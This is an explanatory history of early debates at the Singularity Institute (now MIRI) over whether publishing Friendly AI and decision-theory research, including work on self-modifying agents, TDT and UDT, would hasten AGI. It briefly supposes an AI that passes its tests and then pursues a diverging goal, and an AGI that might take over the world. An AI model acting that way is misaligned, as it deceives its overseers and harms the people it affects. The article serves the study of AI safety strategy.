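# Early worries that Friendly AI research would speed up the development of AGI

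## The Singularity Institute and its plan to build Friendly AI

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was one of the first organisations to work on making advanced AI safe. Three people founded it as a US nonprofit in 2000, and it took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013. Its staff wanted to build what they called Friendly AI, a very capable AI whose goals are good for humanity and remain good as it changes itself. They came to suspect that the theory behind Friendly AI would also help other people build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that humans do. Those people might then build AGI sooner and without making it safe, so the institute's work could hasten the disaster it was trying to prevent.

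### An institute founded to hurry

Eliezer Yudkowsky originally wanted to reach the Singularity, by which he meant the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, as fast as possible. He was a self-taught AI theorist, twenty years old when he posted *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky 1999) to futurist mailing lists on New Year's Day 2000. He proposed building a seed AI, a program that could repeatedly improve its own design and so grow far more capable than its makers made it. He set a target of 2010, and preferably 2005, because he expected nanotechnology weapons to become able to wipe out humanity and wanted an AI in place before then. A private team seemed too slow, so he planned to make the core design open source and have a new industry selling AI programming tools supply the money and labour. He also wanted supporters to be ready to oppose or evade regulation of AI.

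Yudkowsky founded the institute that July with Brian and Sabine Atkins, whom it later described as internet entrepreneurs. Its stated purpose on tax forms was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. When it obtained tax-exempt status in 2001, Yudkowsky sent an announcement to the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group. The Singularity Institute's long-term purpose, according to the announcement, was to "directly implement the Singularity" by designing and teaching the seed AI that would become the first mind beyond the human level.

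Friendliness was in the plan from the start, but as a precaution. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled that in 2001 he had thought of it as something to do "just to be sure". Given one design that might turn out well and another that certainly would, he reasoned, one should choose the second. He did not yet believe that a superintelligence could really convert everything within reach into paperclips.

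By his account, he changed his mind because of a science-fiction story he was trying to write, in which a physical effect forced certain outcomes to happen without any mind planning them. Comparing this effect with human intelligence and natural selection led him to the general idea of an optimisation process, which steers the future towards a narrow range of possible outcomes that need not be good. He looked again at the AI goal system he had designed in 1997 and concluded that it would have exterminated humanity and filled the universe with generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

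In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) dated this realisation to late 2002 and wrote that he stopped in response. He would no longer tell people that he was ready to write code, and he resolved not to proceed until he positively knew that it was safe. Both essays are recollections written six years later. Yudkowsky admitted that he was unsure of the order of events and even of the years, and one commenter remembered most of the events happening about a year earlier.

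The institute still aimed to build AI after the change of mind. In April 2004, *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004), a blog post, quoted the institute's description of itself as "devoted solely to creating the Singularity". The institute moved away from this aim slowly, as the mission statements that Timelines collects from its tax forms roughly show. From 2007 its mission was to develop safe, self-modifying AGI and to foster a community of researchers. From 2010 it was to develop the theory of such a system. By 2013 it was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and building such an intelligence had dropped to the last item on the list, to be done "as necessary".

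### Why safety could not come last

Yudkowsky rejected from early on the idea that safety was a component engineers could fit to a finished AI. If it were, the institute could have worked on the component, published everything and left AGI to others. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defined Friendly AI as the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition covers every later stage of such a system, however far it improves beyond the human level. Yudkowsky therefore ruled out any solution that relies on the AI having limited intelligence or believing false things, since it would fail as the AI grew. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain such an AI by force. Safety therefore had to depend on the AI's own motives, and most of the nearly book-length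 document is about how to design them: how a goal system represents its goals, how it detects mistakes in them, how it learns what its programmers meant, and what happens to all this when the system rewrites itself.

By 2008 Yudkowsky was putting the point more strongly. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, commented under Yudkowsky's essay on his own folly that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss some important things. Yudkowsky replied that "FAI problems are AGI problems", of a kind in which large parts of the solution space are ruled out as unstable. He wrote that doing the right thing "is not a module, it is the AI".

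The fullest defence of this view is in a transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). In it, Yudkowsky estimated that 10 percent of the work would go into the rule by which an AI works out what to value, and 90 percent into the rest of the AI, so that the rule keeps working as the system modifies itself. He reasoned that when a system acquires a false belief, its predictions fail and its healthy parts can detect the error. But no observation contradicts the system's values if a tenth of them go wrong, so that error can survive every later round of self-improvement.

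Yudkowsky also did not trust testing to catch such errors. An AI whose goal is to produce smiles, for example, might at first be able to do so only by making people happy. After it passes ten thousand trials, its programmers conclude that its goal is to make people happy. Then it gains the power to make smiling faces directly, and does so, though its goal has not changed. He thought that programmers could add ordinary components to a Friendly architecture, but could not add Friendliness to a large system built without it.

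If nine-tenths of Friendly AI research is about how to make an AI work and keep working, it is mostly AGI research, which is a problem for the institute because someone with no interest in the other tenth could use it. Yudkowsky himself pointed out in the Open Philanthropy conversation that an AI has to work to be safe but can work without being safe.

Two of the others present doubted the premise. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, thought that the more technical work people do on safety, the later they can add it when building an AI. Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, asked whether a vision system trained by ordinary statistical methods would make a larger system unsafe, and Yudkowsky agreed that it would not. He demanded rigour only for the parts that choose actions and the parts that change the system. That concession narrows the portion of an AI that safety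 theory has to cover, and so reduces the amount of useful AGI design that could leak.

In the same conversation, Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, guessed that the easiest route to AGI was a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrow algorithms, with an architecture quite unlike anything one would build for safety. If he was right, the theory of a clean and provable architecture might be nearly useless to the people most likely to build AGI first. The worry about spillover, meaning advances in capabilities that result from safety research, is strongest if building AGI safely and building it quickly require mostly the same work. The institute's staff believed that Friendly AI was mostly AGI research, but also that the fast route looked quite different, and these beliefs are in tension.

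### A small, closed team

Yudkowsky gave up on open source within months of the institute's founding, at first for practical reasons and well before he changed his mind about the danger. The institute now planned to use a private research team, because he thought he had found a way to build a seed AI with fewer resources. In July 2001 someone on a mailing list asked why the institute did not recruit open-source volunteers. Yudkowsky (2001), in a message headed *Re: question for the singularity institute people*, answered that open source suits projects that are already well understood, that have running code to attract contributors, and that a loose group can develop roughly in step. Building a mind met none of these conditions and would need "a very tightly knit team". In a second message that day, Yudkowsky (2001) allowed that a part-time volunteer might write a separable piece, but still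 described the work as "a closed-source project". Neither message mentions the danger that others might misuse the code.

The Singularity Institute planned to have a tiny team. A 2003 recruiting page, which the blog post *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017) quotes at length, warned that there might be "a limited number of slots for nongeniuses". Yudkowsky wrote on the page that much of it was meant to scare people away.

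Once Yudkowsky thought that an AGI built without a theory of Friendliness would be a catastrophe, having one group both develop the theory and build the system had a second use. Such a group never has to share the theory, and if it keeps its solutions to AGI problems secret, they don't help anyone else build AGI sooner. Publishing, by contrast, offered little benefit. In the Open Philanthropy conversation, Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of approaching an AGI project on the brink of disaster and giving it results that would make its AI safe. By then he accepted that the successful project need not be "in MIRI's basement", but he thought its builders would have to have worked with the right level of concern from the beginning.

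Legg pointed out an obvious weakness in the plan. He argued that the institute was one small group among many, attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. He thought it would probably not be first, and that its work would then probably not matter. Yudkowsky answered that being first with an unsafe AI is worth nothing, and that nobody can see what the problem requires while watching the competition. This is hard to fault as a rule for the institute's own conduct, but it does not address Legg's concern about what happens if a less careful group finishes first.

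Other critics disliked the secrecy itself. In *Open Source AI*, Hibbard (2008) argued that open designs would encourage cooperation instead of competition and would reassure the public that experts they trust were involved in the decisions. He found the institute's political position "puzzling". Hibbard saw the danger as an AI controlled by a few people, while Yudkowsky saw it as one that nobody controlled, which partly explains why they reached opposite conclusions about publishing.

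### Differential progress as a race

The institute never expected to stop AI research, but its staff hoped to influence the order in which advances arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that people probably cannot prevent a feasible technology with large commercial value, but that they can affect how fast different technologies are developed and in what order. His policy of differential technological development was to hold back dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. In *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon extended the policy from technologies to ideas and called it differential intellectual progress, usually shortened to differential progress. Applied to AI, it means advancing knowledge of safety faster than knowledge of capabilities,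 so that people know how to build a safe superhuman AI before anyone can build an arbitrary one.

A little arithmetic shows what this requires of any one project. Let the safety margin be the date at which AGI arrives minus the date at which a usable safety theory is ready. A positive margin means that the theory comes first. Suppose a research project brings the theory forward by *s* years and AGI forward by *a* years. Then

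new margin = old margin + *s* − *a*

and the project widens the margin only if *s* is greater than *a*.

If AGI would otherwise arrive in 2045 and the theory of Friendly AI in 2050, the theory would be five years late. A project that brought the theory forward by eight years and AGI by two would change those dates to 2042 and 2043, so the theory would arrive a year early. If the project instead brought AGI forward by nine years, AGI would arrive in 2036 and the theory would be six years late. The world would then have been better off without the research, even though it succeeded in bringing the theory forward by eight years.

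Nobody knows these dates, so it is more realistic to treat the margin as a range of possible values. With a bell curve centered on the same figures and a standard deviation of ten years, the chance that the theory comes first is about 31 percent without a project. It rises to 54 percent when *a* is two and falls to 27 percent when *a* is nine, so under this much uncertainty a single project changes the odds but rarely determines which comes first.

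The model shows why secrecy appealed to the institute, since a closed team hopes to keep *s* while cutting *a* to almost nothing. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, told the institute in the Open Philanthropy conversation that the philosophical problems would be easier to solve later, with more advanced AI available to experiment on. In the model's terms, he thought that early theory produces a small *s*. The model does not account for who uses the theory. If Yudkowsky was right that nobody can add safety to a finished system, a theory that is ready in time helps only if the people who build the first AGI have designed around it.

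### Four routes from safety work to AGI

Publishing insights is the most obvious way for safety research to raise *a*. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote and never released, revised its own rules of thumb and had some success at playing games and designing circuits. In 2000 Yudkowsky called it the best existing example of a seed AI and said that a thousand programmers would be playing with the source code if they could get it, a good sign for the industry he hoped to start. Later, in the forum thread *Let's reimplement Eurisko*, a commenter was glad that the code had stayed private, because that approach leads "only to AGI" and not to Friendly AI. The plan had once been for many people to build on a good idea, but this was now seen as a hazard.

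Private work can be leaked or stolen, and a nearly finished design is the worst thing to lose. Yudkowsky described an optimiser as a model that links actions to outcomes, plus a function that ranks the outcomes. He wrote in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that such a system would steer the future anywhere, given the corresponding function. A thief could therefore keep the model and replace the function, or take the model before anyone had settled on a function. Theft may have been unlikely, though, because outsiders seldom steal unproven abstract ideas, and for most of its history the institute had nothing that resembled a finished design.

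The institute's outreach could also speed up AGI development. The institute set out to persuade AI researchers that AGI could be the most important technology ever built, and its 2001 announcement to the Foresight Institute already mentioned evangelising Friendly AI to other projects. Anyone who accepted that AGI was important but not that it was dangerous had a reason to start building it. Yudkowsky wrote that the AGI researchers he argued with found the thought of a rival finishing first very real and the thought of killing everyone by mistake much less so. Telling such researchers that the stakes are enormous may only make them hurry.

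The institute could also have sped up AGI by drawing money and attention to it. From 2006 it ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit. Bailey (2007) reported on the second one for the magazine *Reason*, in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* About 600 people came. Yudkowsky spoke, and so did people who were trying to build AGI. Ben Goertzel of the company Novamente wanted to raise AI "babies" in virtual worlds. Peter Voss of Adaptive A.I. thought AIs were quite likely in less than five years and talked about ending poverty. Bailey came away hoping that the institute would create friendly AI first, but an investor in the audience could as easily have come away wanting to fund Voss. Doing the research in a closed laboratory would not prevent this, because people can get excited about the prospect of AGI without any technical result leaking.

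## Yudkowsky's refusal to publish a theory of self-modifying agents

Yudkowsky thought it was too dangerous to publish a theory of how an AI could rewrite its own program without losing its goals. He called this a theory of reflective decision systems, meaning systems that reason about themselves when they make decisions. He believed that a constructive theory, one that people could build from, would necessarily also be a theory of seed AI. He thought it would be "a weapon of math destruction", which people could use to do harm sooner than they could use it to do good. Any value he saw in publicity was in explaining the problem rather than giving out a solution.

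A commenter on LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky started in 2009, later quoted the remark without a date in a thread about the institute's fundraising. It probably comes from around 2006. Yudkowsky ranked reflective decision systems in it as the world's second most important math problem, and in May 2006 someone on the SL4 mailing list wrote to him about a talk on recursion as the most important math problem.

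### What the theory would have to explain

Ordinary decision theory describes an agent with beliefs and a utility function, which assigns each possible outcome a number for how good it is. To score an action *a*, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome *o* by its probability given that action, and adds up the results:

expected utility of *a* = sum over all *o* of P(*o* given *a*) × U(*o*)

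In classical decision theory, an agent scores each possible action and takes the one with the highest score. This works well enough for an action such as betting on a horse. But suppose the action is to replace the agent's own program with a new program, B. The outcome now depends on what B will do. B can rewrite itself too, so its behaviour depends on which program C it would choose, and C's behaviour depends on the program after that. The agent cannot score the first rewrite without scoring all the later ones, and there is no last one to start from. In his reply on SL4, Yudkowsky wrote that he had not been able to describe rigorously how such an agent would change its source code, including the code that makes the changes, because classical decision theory runs into this infinite recursion.

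Proofs look like a solution, since one proof can cover infinitely many cases. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had designed the Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites itself only after it proves that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. In October 2004, Yudkowsky pointed out a difficulty with replacing the part of the machine that checks proofs. The machine would first have to prove that anything the new checker accepts is true. Ben Goertzel suggested that it could prove something weaker, namely that any statement the new checker accepts is either true or one the old checker would also have accepted. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, thought the designers could solve the whole problem by choosing the right axioms at the start. In a passage Yudkowsky quoted the next day, Dai proposed building the utility function into the axioms and accepting only rewrites that come with a proof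 of higher expected utility.

Goertzel's version still requires the machine to trust its old checker, and a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955 is an obstacle to this. Löb showed that a consistent formal system T that is strong enough for arithmetic can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only when T already proves P. Suppose an agent acts only when T proves that the action is safe, and it is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule. To conclude that the successor will be safe, the agent must get from "T proves that this action is safe" to "this action is safe" for actions it has not yet examined. Löb's theorem rules this out. The agent could approve a successor that relies on a weaker system than T, but the next successor would need a weaker one still, so each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

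### Why a solution would serve any goal

None of this reasoning depends on what the utility function U ranks highly, and Yudkowsky deliberately kept the choice of goal out of his work. In the 2006 message he said that he was working on a simplified agent, whose utility function does not depend on facts about the world. He knew that this was false of humans, who revise their goals and moral principles as they learn. He suggested that a more realistic agent might act as if its utility function were the result of a computation described inside a box that it could partly see into. But he thought this complication had nothing to do with the recursion, so he left it out. Had he succeeded, he would have had a theory of how an agent could keep a goal, but not of which goal to give it. A careless builder could have used the theory at once with any goal, while a careful one would still have had to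 work out which goal to choose.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay about his own folly reached a similar conclusion by thinking about software bugs. An overflow error, for example, might change the value an AI places on cheesecake from 10^-3 to 10^50. A robust solution to Friendliness would therefore need an implementation that keeps all the theory's guarantees, down to the hardware, and anyone who completed it would already have built an AGI.

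The danger also depends on whether careless builders need the theory. In the LessWrong thread *Why don’t you think SingInst is worth supporting when Carl does?*, a commenter was beginning to suspect that an AGI would need insights about reflection to be truly dangerous. The institute's support for decision theory might then make it "one of the most dangerous institutions around", though its research did little harm if the suspicion was wrong. Someone replied that a chess computer wins without reflection, and that an AGI could likewise model the world and perhaps take it over. Any self-understanding it needed might develop indirectly, for instance from modelling the people who opposed it. The history of AI since then favours this reply, because the most capable systems are neural networks that learn from data, and their makers did not need a theory of reflective decisions to build them.

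### The comparison with AIXI

Some people in the fundraising thread saw no reason to keep the theory secret. One of them accepted secrecy about direct steps towards an AI, since someone else might supply the last one percent. But this commenter thought a theory for guaranteeing Friendliness would probably benefit from many readers and be useless to anyone trying to build an AI quickly.

The commenter who had quoted Yudkowsky's remark doubted it for another reason: computer scientists already had ideal theories of intelligence, and these had not helped much. Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction, considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives a program *n* bits long a weight of 2^-*n*, so the simplest explanations count most. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised, combines this predictor with a rule for choosing the actions with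 the highest expected reward. No computer can run either exactly. The commenter thought they were of little use for building approximations, and that an ideal solution to decision theory would probably be no more useful.

Another commenter suggested that by "reflective decision systems" Yudkowsky had meant only a theory of agents that modify themselves. This is a good answer as far as AIXI goes, because Hutter's mathematics places the agent outside the world it acts on, where nothing can alter its program. AIXI's lack of practical use is therefore little evidence about a theory of self-modification. Yudkowsky had also said that solutions would be specific to particular architectures, which would make them more like engineering designs than like AIXI. The person who had wanted many readers granted that secrecy made sense for a purely practical tool that kept a self-modifying AI stable without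 helping to make it Friendly.

The work the institute eventually published on this problem was abstract. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013) announced a draft paper of about 20,000 words on research by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, which they had refined with others at two workshops. A tiling agent approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats. The most straightforward way to formalise this ran into Löb's theorem, and the paper offered only partial workarounds. In 2015 MIRI published a report on reliable reasoning for self-improving agents and a paper on reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI.

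So within a decade of Yudkowsky's warning, the institute was openly publishing research on the problem he had warned about. Nothing suggests that these papers brought AGI closer, which supports the commenter who compared such theories to AIXI. But this is a weak test of Yudkowsky's claim, because neither he nor anyone else at the institute had found the constructive theory he feared.

### Timeless decision theory

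Readers of LessWrong sometimes confused this unpublished theory with timeless decision theory (TDT), which Yudkowsky was slow to write up. The term "reflective decision theory" added to the confusion because it was used in two senses. Edge's author profile *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky* describes it as a foundation for agents that keep stable preferences while they rewrite their source code. But the wiki contributor radical_negative_one, in *Reflective Decision Theory*, used the term for any theory whose choices an agent does not regret afterwards, and gave TDT as Yudkowsky's proposed solution.

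TDT is about choice and is usually introduced through a puzzle. William Newcomb of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory invented the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first analysed it in 1969, according to the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*. A being that predicts people's choices almost perfectly sets out two boxes. Box A holds $1,000. Box B holds $1 million if the being predicted that the player would take only B, and nothing if it predicted that the player would take both. The being then leaves, and the player chooses.

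If the predictions are right 99 percent of the time, people who take only B receive $990,000 on average, and people who take both receive $11,000. Yet causal decision theory, which scores an action by what it causes, favours taking both. The money is already in the boxes, so taking A as well adds $1,000 whatever B holds. Evidential decision theory scores an action by what it is evidence for, and it favours taking only B, since that is a sign that B is full. But it goes wrong when an action is merely a symptom. Suppose that smoking is harmless, and that a gene causes both cancer and a taste for smoking. An evidential agent would give up smoking to avoid bad news about its genes, though giving up does nothing for its health.

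TDT gives the attractive answer in both cases. According to the LessWrong Wiki, the theory treats an agent as carrying out an abstract computation, and the agent should choose as though its choice fixed that computation's result. If the being made its prediction by working through the same computation as the player, the result determines both the prediction and the choice, so a player who follows TDT takes only B. The smoker's computation does not determine which genes the smoker has, so a TDT agent goes on smoking. For similar reasons, two TDT agents that know they reason alike will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

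The theory has some bearing on self-modification. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) argued that causal and evidential agents would choose to imitate a TDT agent on a large class of problems if they could. For example, a causal agent that expects to meet the being tomorrow would rewrite itself today to take only box B, because the rewrite would cause the being to fill that box. This example shows one change that such an agent would want to make, but not how an agent could check that a change is safe, which was the problem Yudkowsky had failed to solve in 2006.

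### Why the write-up took so long

When Yudkowsky commented that a proper discussion of Newcomb's problem would take a whole series of posts, he already considered the problem solved, apart from some loose ends in the mathematics. In the same comment, he repeated a standing offer to write a PhD thesis on problems of this type. By 2009 Wei Dai had tired of waiting. Seeing "little hope" that Yudkowsky would publish timeless decision theory (TDT) any time soon, Dai set out an alternative in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the beginnings of updateless decision theory. Dai also asked why Yudkowsky had not said earlier that TDT was mainly about logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about facts that one could deduce from what one already knows but has not had time to work out, since people had wasted time guessing.

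Yudkowsky responded with *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), a list of ideas from which a reader with enough background could recreate the theory. He explained the theory further in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, which began as a reply to the philosopher Gary Drescher. The long manuscript followed in 2010.

Little of this delay looks like caution, since someone who thinks a theory is dangerous does not post its components. In December 2009, the institute's *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* listed decision theory among the "non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI". Yudkowsky said TDT was unusual in that he could talk about it openly, which also implies there were other things he felt he could not discuss.

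According to a commenter in the fundraising thread, Yudkowsky had given two reasons for holding the work back. He wanted to see whether a university would give him a PhD for it, which fits his standing offer. He was also using decision theory to test potential Friendly AI researchers. No existing qualification covered the skills he wanted, so he looked for raw talent, and a problem with a published answer is a poor test of talent. The second reason can explain only the earlier part of the delay, since the 2009 posts revealed most of the answer.

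The theory was also unfinished. In 2009 Yudkowsky had an equation for the central decision rule, but he had not managed to formalise part of it, and he did not know how to add logical uncertainty to the causal diagrams with full rigour. He refused to cover the gaps with Greek letters, as he thought other decision theorists had done. The 2010 manuscript did not fill them. One reader, in a comment that opens *Does anyone else agree that, as a piece of expository writing*, looked for the promised formal algorithm and instead found a note that the manuscript "was cut off here".

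The theory of self-modifying agents was even further from completion. In a 2011 interview, Yudkowsky said he planned to write a book on rationality and then study mathematics for at least a year before devoting himself to the theory. As far as anyone can tell, his refusal to publish it was sincere, but for years he had no such theory to publish.

### The complaint that nobody could check

Outsiders cannot easily tell a researcher who is hiding a result from one who has none. A critic commenting on the 2008 essay said Yudkowsky's position "is never put to the test" and so was safe from public refutation. Another told him on LessWrong that an advance nobody writes down might as well not exist. Yudkowsky answered that such critics would never be satisfied. Once he had invented something, he said, they would want a journal article, then the support of prominent scholars, and then the agreement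 of the whole field.

That may have been true of some of them, but it did not answer a more careful objection in the same discussion. One participant argued that a scientific description should be detailed enough for a reader to find any flaw in it. Someone who tried to rebuild TDT from its ingredients and got stuck could not tell whether the mistake was theirs or Yudkowsky's. They would probably give up, and any flaw in the theory would go unnoticed.

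The fuller publication of TDT's successor let readers follow and judge a dispute about the theory. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares set out formal versions of their theory and its rivals and compared the choices each would make. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz could then say exactly where he disagreed. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), he considered a version of Newcomb's problem in which the player can see into both boxes. He held that taking both is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more, even though people who take only one usually end up richer.

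Yudkowsky openly admitted that he had not solved the problem of self-modifying agents. But his claim that a solution would be dangerous rested on his own judgment of what it would look like, and donors had to decide whether to trust that judgment. One LessWrong commenter thought the institute was the most important organisation in the world if its theories were right, and unimportant if they were wrong. The commenter planned not to donate until they were rich enough to ask for a few hours of Yudkowsky's time to find out whether the theories were right.

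## The argument over publishing updateless decision theory, 2010–2012

Yudkowsky could keep his own ideas to himself, but by 2010 other LessWrong members were also working on decision theory and AGI and posting what they found. Many of them did not work for the Singularity Institute, so the community had to decide what was safe to publish. The argument came to centre on updateless decision theory because Wei Dai, who devised it, began to think that nobody should write it up for academic journals.

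### The 2010 disputes over posting AGI ideas

In one thread, a LessWrong member had begun a series of articles about AI, and another member told him that the sensible thing was not to publicise the work. Someone quoted Anna Salamon, who had described the institute's task as to "discover differential equations before anyone who isn't concerned with friendliness has ...". A defender of the articles replied that nobody can discover differential equations without discovering algebra first. If researchers don't yet understand how intelligence works, they need the same preliminary results for Friendly AI as for any other AI, and can only decide who sees them.

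The member who wanted restraint suggested that the writer join the institute or the Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's research group at Oxford. Such a group would probably share its insights only after a long probation, while it watched for signs that he might put his scientific reputation ahead of the effect on the world. It would also want him to commit for life. The defender called this security through obscurity, since it relied on the group being on the right track and on nobody else finding it. Open discussion would at least let people who cared about safety frame the subject.

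The first member answered that no better-tested practice existed for this problem. The nearest precedent was how the great powers tried to restrict technical knowledge for decades after the Second World War. American companies, for example, needed government permission to export high-end computers and machine tools to the Soviet Union and its allies. Unlike the institute, which could only ask people not to post, those governments could enforce their restrictions by law and inspect shipments.

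The two sides also disagreed about the chance of a hard takeoff, in which an AI goes quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The defender had heard that the economist Robin Hanson put the chance below 1 percent, though another commenter recalled that Hanson doubted he had ever given that figure. Someone else thought even 0.1 percent was too high to allow public discussion of how to build an AI. The universe will last for billions of years, so a small reduction in the risk of extinction is worth a very long delay. That argument would justify suppressing almost any AI research, however little it contributed to AGI. It also assumes that secrecy lowers the risk, which the two sides disputed.

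In another thread from 2010, a critic of the institute argued for a large and diverse research community that would collaborate with universities. Vladimir Nesov, a regular contributor on decision theory, agreed that a larger community would have advantages. But he worried that by what he called the end-game, researchers would have built many Friendly AI tools that anyone could use to make an AGI with arbitrary goals relatively easily. The critic accepted that this could justify secrecy, but argued that people who asked for that much trust would have to meet very high standards of judgment and scruple, and did not think the institute's staff had met them.

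One commenter tried to separate the safe parts of the theory from the dangerous ones. A theory of preference, which would define exactly what humans want, seemed safe. It would be like the formal statement of an unsolved conjecture in number theory, which lets mathematicians recognise a correct proof but does not give them one. But the commenter was unsure even of this, because with enough time and computing power, someone might need only a precise definition of the goal to start an AI improving itself. The published theory would then be a "weapon of math destruction", as Yudkowsky had called his own unfinished theory.

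### How updateless decision theory works

Dai's theory grew out of public discussion on LessWrong. According to *Timeline of decision theory*, Nesov introduced a puzzle called counterfactual mugging on 19 March 2009, and Dai posted the theory on 13 August. In the puzzle, a reliable predictor named Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the player for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the player $10,000, but only if it predicts that the player would have paid the $100 on heads. The coin lands heads, and Omega asks for the $100.

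A player who reasons from what they now know will refuse. The coin has landed, the $10,000 is out of reach, and paying only loses $100. Before the toss, though, the same player would have wanted to be someone who pays, because that is worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

on average. Both causal and evidential decision theory lead to this reversal, according to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, which calls them dynamically inconsistent. Like a causal agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem, an AI that follows either theory has a reason to rewrite itself beforehand. Self-modification is risky, so people who wanted a safe AI had reason to look for a decision theory that gives it no such incentive.

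An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) does not ask what is best given what it has just seen. It asks which rule for responding to observations would have been best to adopt before it saw anything, and then does what that rule prescribes. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote this as a formula. Let *f* be a rule that assigns an output to every possible input, and let *E* be one possible history of the world. The agent scores each rule by

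EU(*f*) = sum over all *E* of M(*f*, *E*) × U(*E*)

where U is the agent's utility function, and M(*f*, *E*) is the weight the agent gives to history *E* if it follows *f*. It finds the rule with the highest score once, and then looks up what the rule prescribes for whatever input it receives. In the puzzle, "pay on heads" scores $4,950 more than "refuse on heads", so the agent pays, even though it can see that the coin has landed heads.

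An agent like this can still learn from evidence, since its rule can prescribe different outputs for different inputs. Dai gave the example of an urn with five red and five white balls, from which someone draws the balls one by one while the AI predicts the chance that each will be red. The best rule is to answer with the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. After two red draws, the agent answers 3/8, as an ordinary reasoner would, but it does so by following a rule chosen in advance, without ruling out any possibilities. *Another attempt to explain UDT*, an informal account from November 2010, puts the idea differently: an agent that cannot tell which of several situations it is in should act as though it were in all of them, since its choice affects them all.

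In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai left two large gaps in the theory. First, the agent needs a way to judge what would follow from each possible output. When Omega predicts by running a copy of the agent's program, for example, the agent has to reason about the result of a computation it has not finished, which is a case of logical uncertainty. Dai had no method for this and assumed that the agent had a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplied the weights M. Second, he had no way to translate what people value into the function U.

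These gaps affect how dangerous the theory could be. Someone with a goal of their own would not need the missing translation of human values, but they would still need the mathematical intuition subroutine. A program that could judge the consequences of any choice would already be a large part of an AGI. As published, UDT described how an agent should use that ability, but not how to build it.

### Why Dai did not want academic papers

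The institute had its own reasons to want more formal publications. *Is community-collaborative article production possible?*, by a newcomer there, reported that 30 to 60 papers' worth of material existed only in blog posts, mailing lists and people's heads. Formal articles could persuade clever people to take AI risk seriously, and would make the institute more credible to large donors such as the Gates Foundation.

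Vladimir Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it and had worked out versions of UDT based on mathematical proofs, had tried to write up some of this work and given up. He hated the padding that journals seemed to require, and he admired a 1950 paper by John Nash that did not explain why its subject mattered. He had also given "a lot of weight" to Dai's opinion that publishing UDT might be dangerous. But he now understood Dai to think that the really dangerous topic was logical uncertainty, and that Slepnev's mathematical results might usefully distract people from it. Luke Muehlhauser offered to have other people add the explanations, and Slepnev decided to try again.

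Dai replied that the remark about distraction had been a joke. He also told the others not to take his views on publication too seriously, because he was confused and conflicted, and part of him just wanted to see the puzzles solved. He was most unsure about the social consequences. If the institute could keep "ownership" of the ideas, it could use them to draw attention to AI risk. But he thought publication would most likely have one of two other results:

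- Academics would ignore the theory.
- Academics would adopt it without the concern about AI risk. They would remember the institute for one obvious-looking idea and try the idea out in their own AI programs.

The institute would gain little in either case. In the second, it would also have drawn people into decision theory who saw the field only as a good source of technical results. Even if UDT was not a blueprint for anything, Dai was afraid of starting a field whose members would solve the remaining problems without caring who used the solutions.

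Academic philosophers mostly ignored the theory, but this is weak evidence of what effect papers would have had in 2011, because Dai's opposition was one reason there were none. The closest test is a later paper by Yudkowsky and Soares on functional decision theory, which is similar to UDT. Wolfgang Schwarz refereed it for a philosophy journal and recommended accepting it after major revisions, but the editors rejected it. He published his report, *On Functional Decision Theory*, partly to explain why the account "has a hard time gaining traction in academic philosophy". The philosopher Hilary Greaves has also said that nobody had written up these theories with the precision philosophers expect. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a MIRI paper on functional decision theory, did eventually appear in the *Journal of Philosophy*. Dai has since said that he could not find a rigorous version of UDT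 without serious open problems, and that he is no longer sure it is on the right track.

In April 2012, Dai made his general case in *Reframing the Problem of AI Progress*. He disliked the phrase "AI risk" because it suggests a small chance of a sudden accident, so researchers whose own programs will obviously not destroy the Earth conclude that their work is harmless. He argued that the real problem is to build or become a superintelligence that shares human values, and that progress is bad if it brings forward the deadline for solving this problem without helping to solve it. Such work has an *s* of zero and an *a* above zero, so it narrows the safety margin. His suggested remedies included persuading the most promising AI researchers to change careers and hiring some of them to work in secret.

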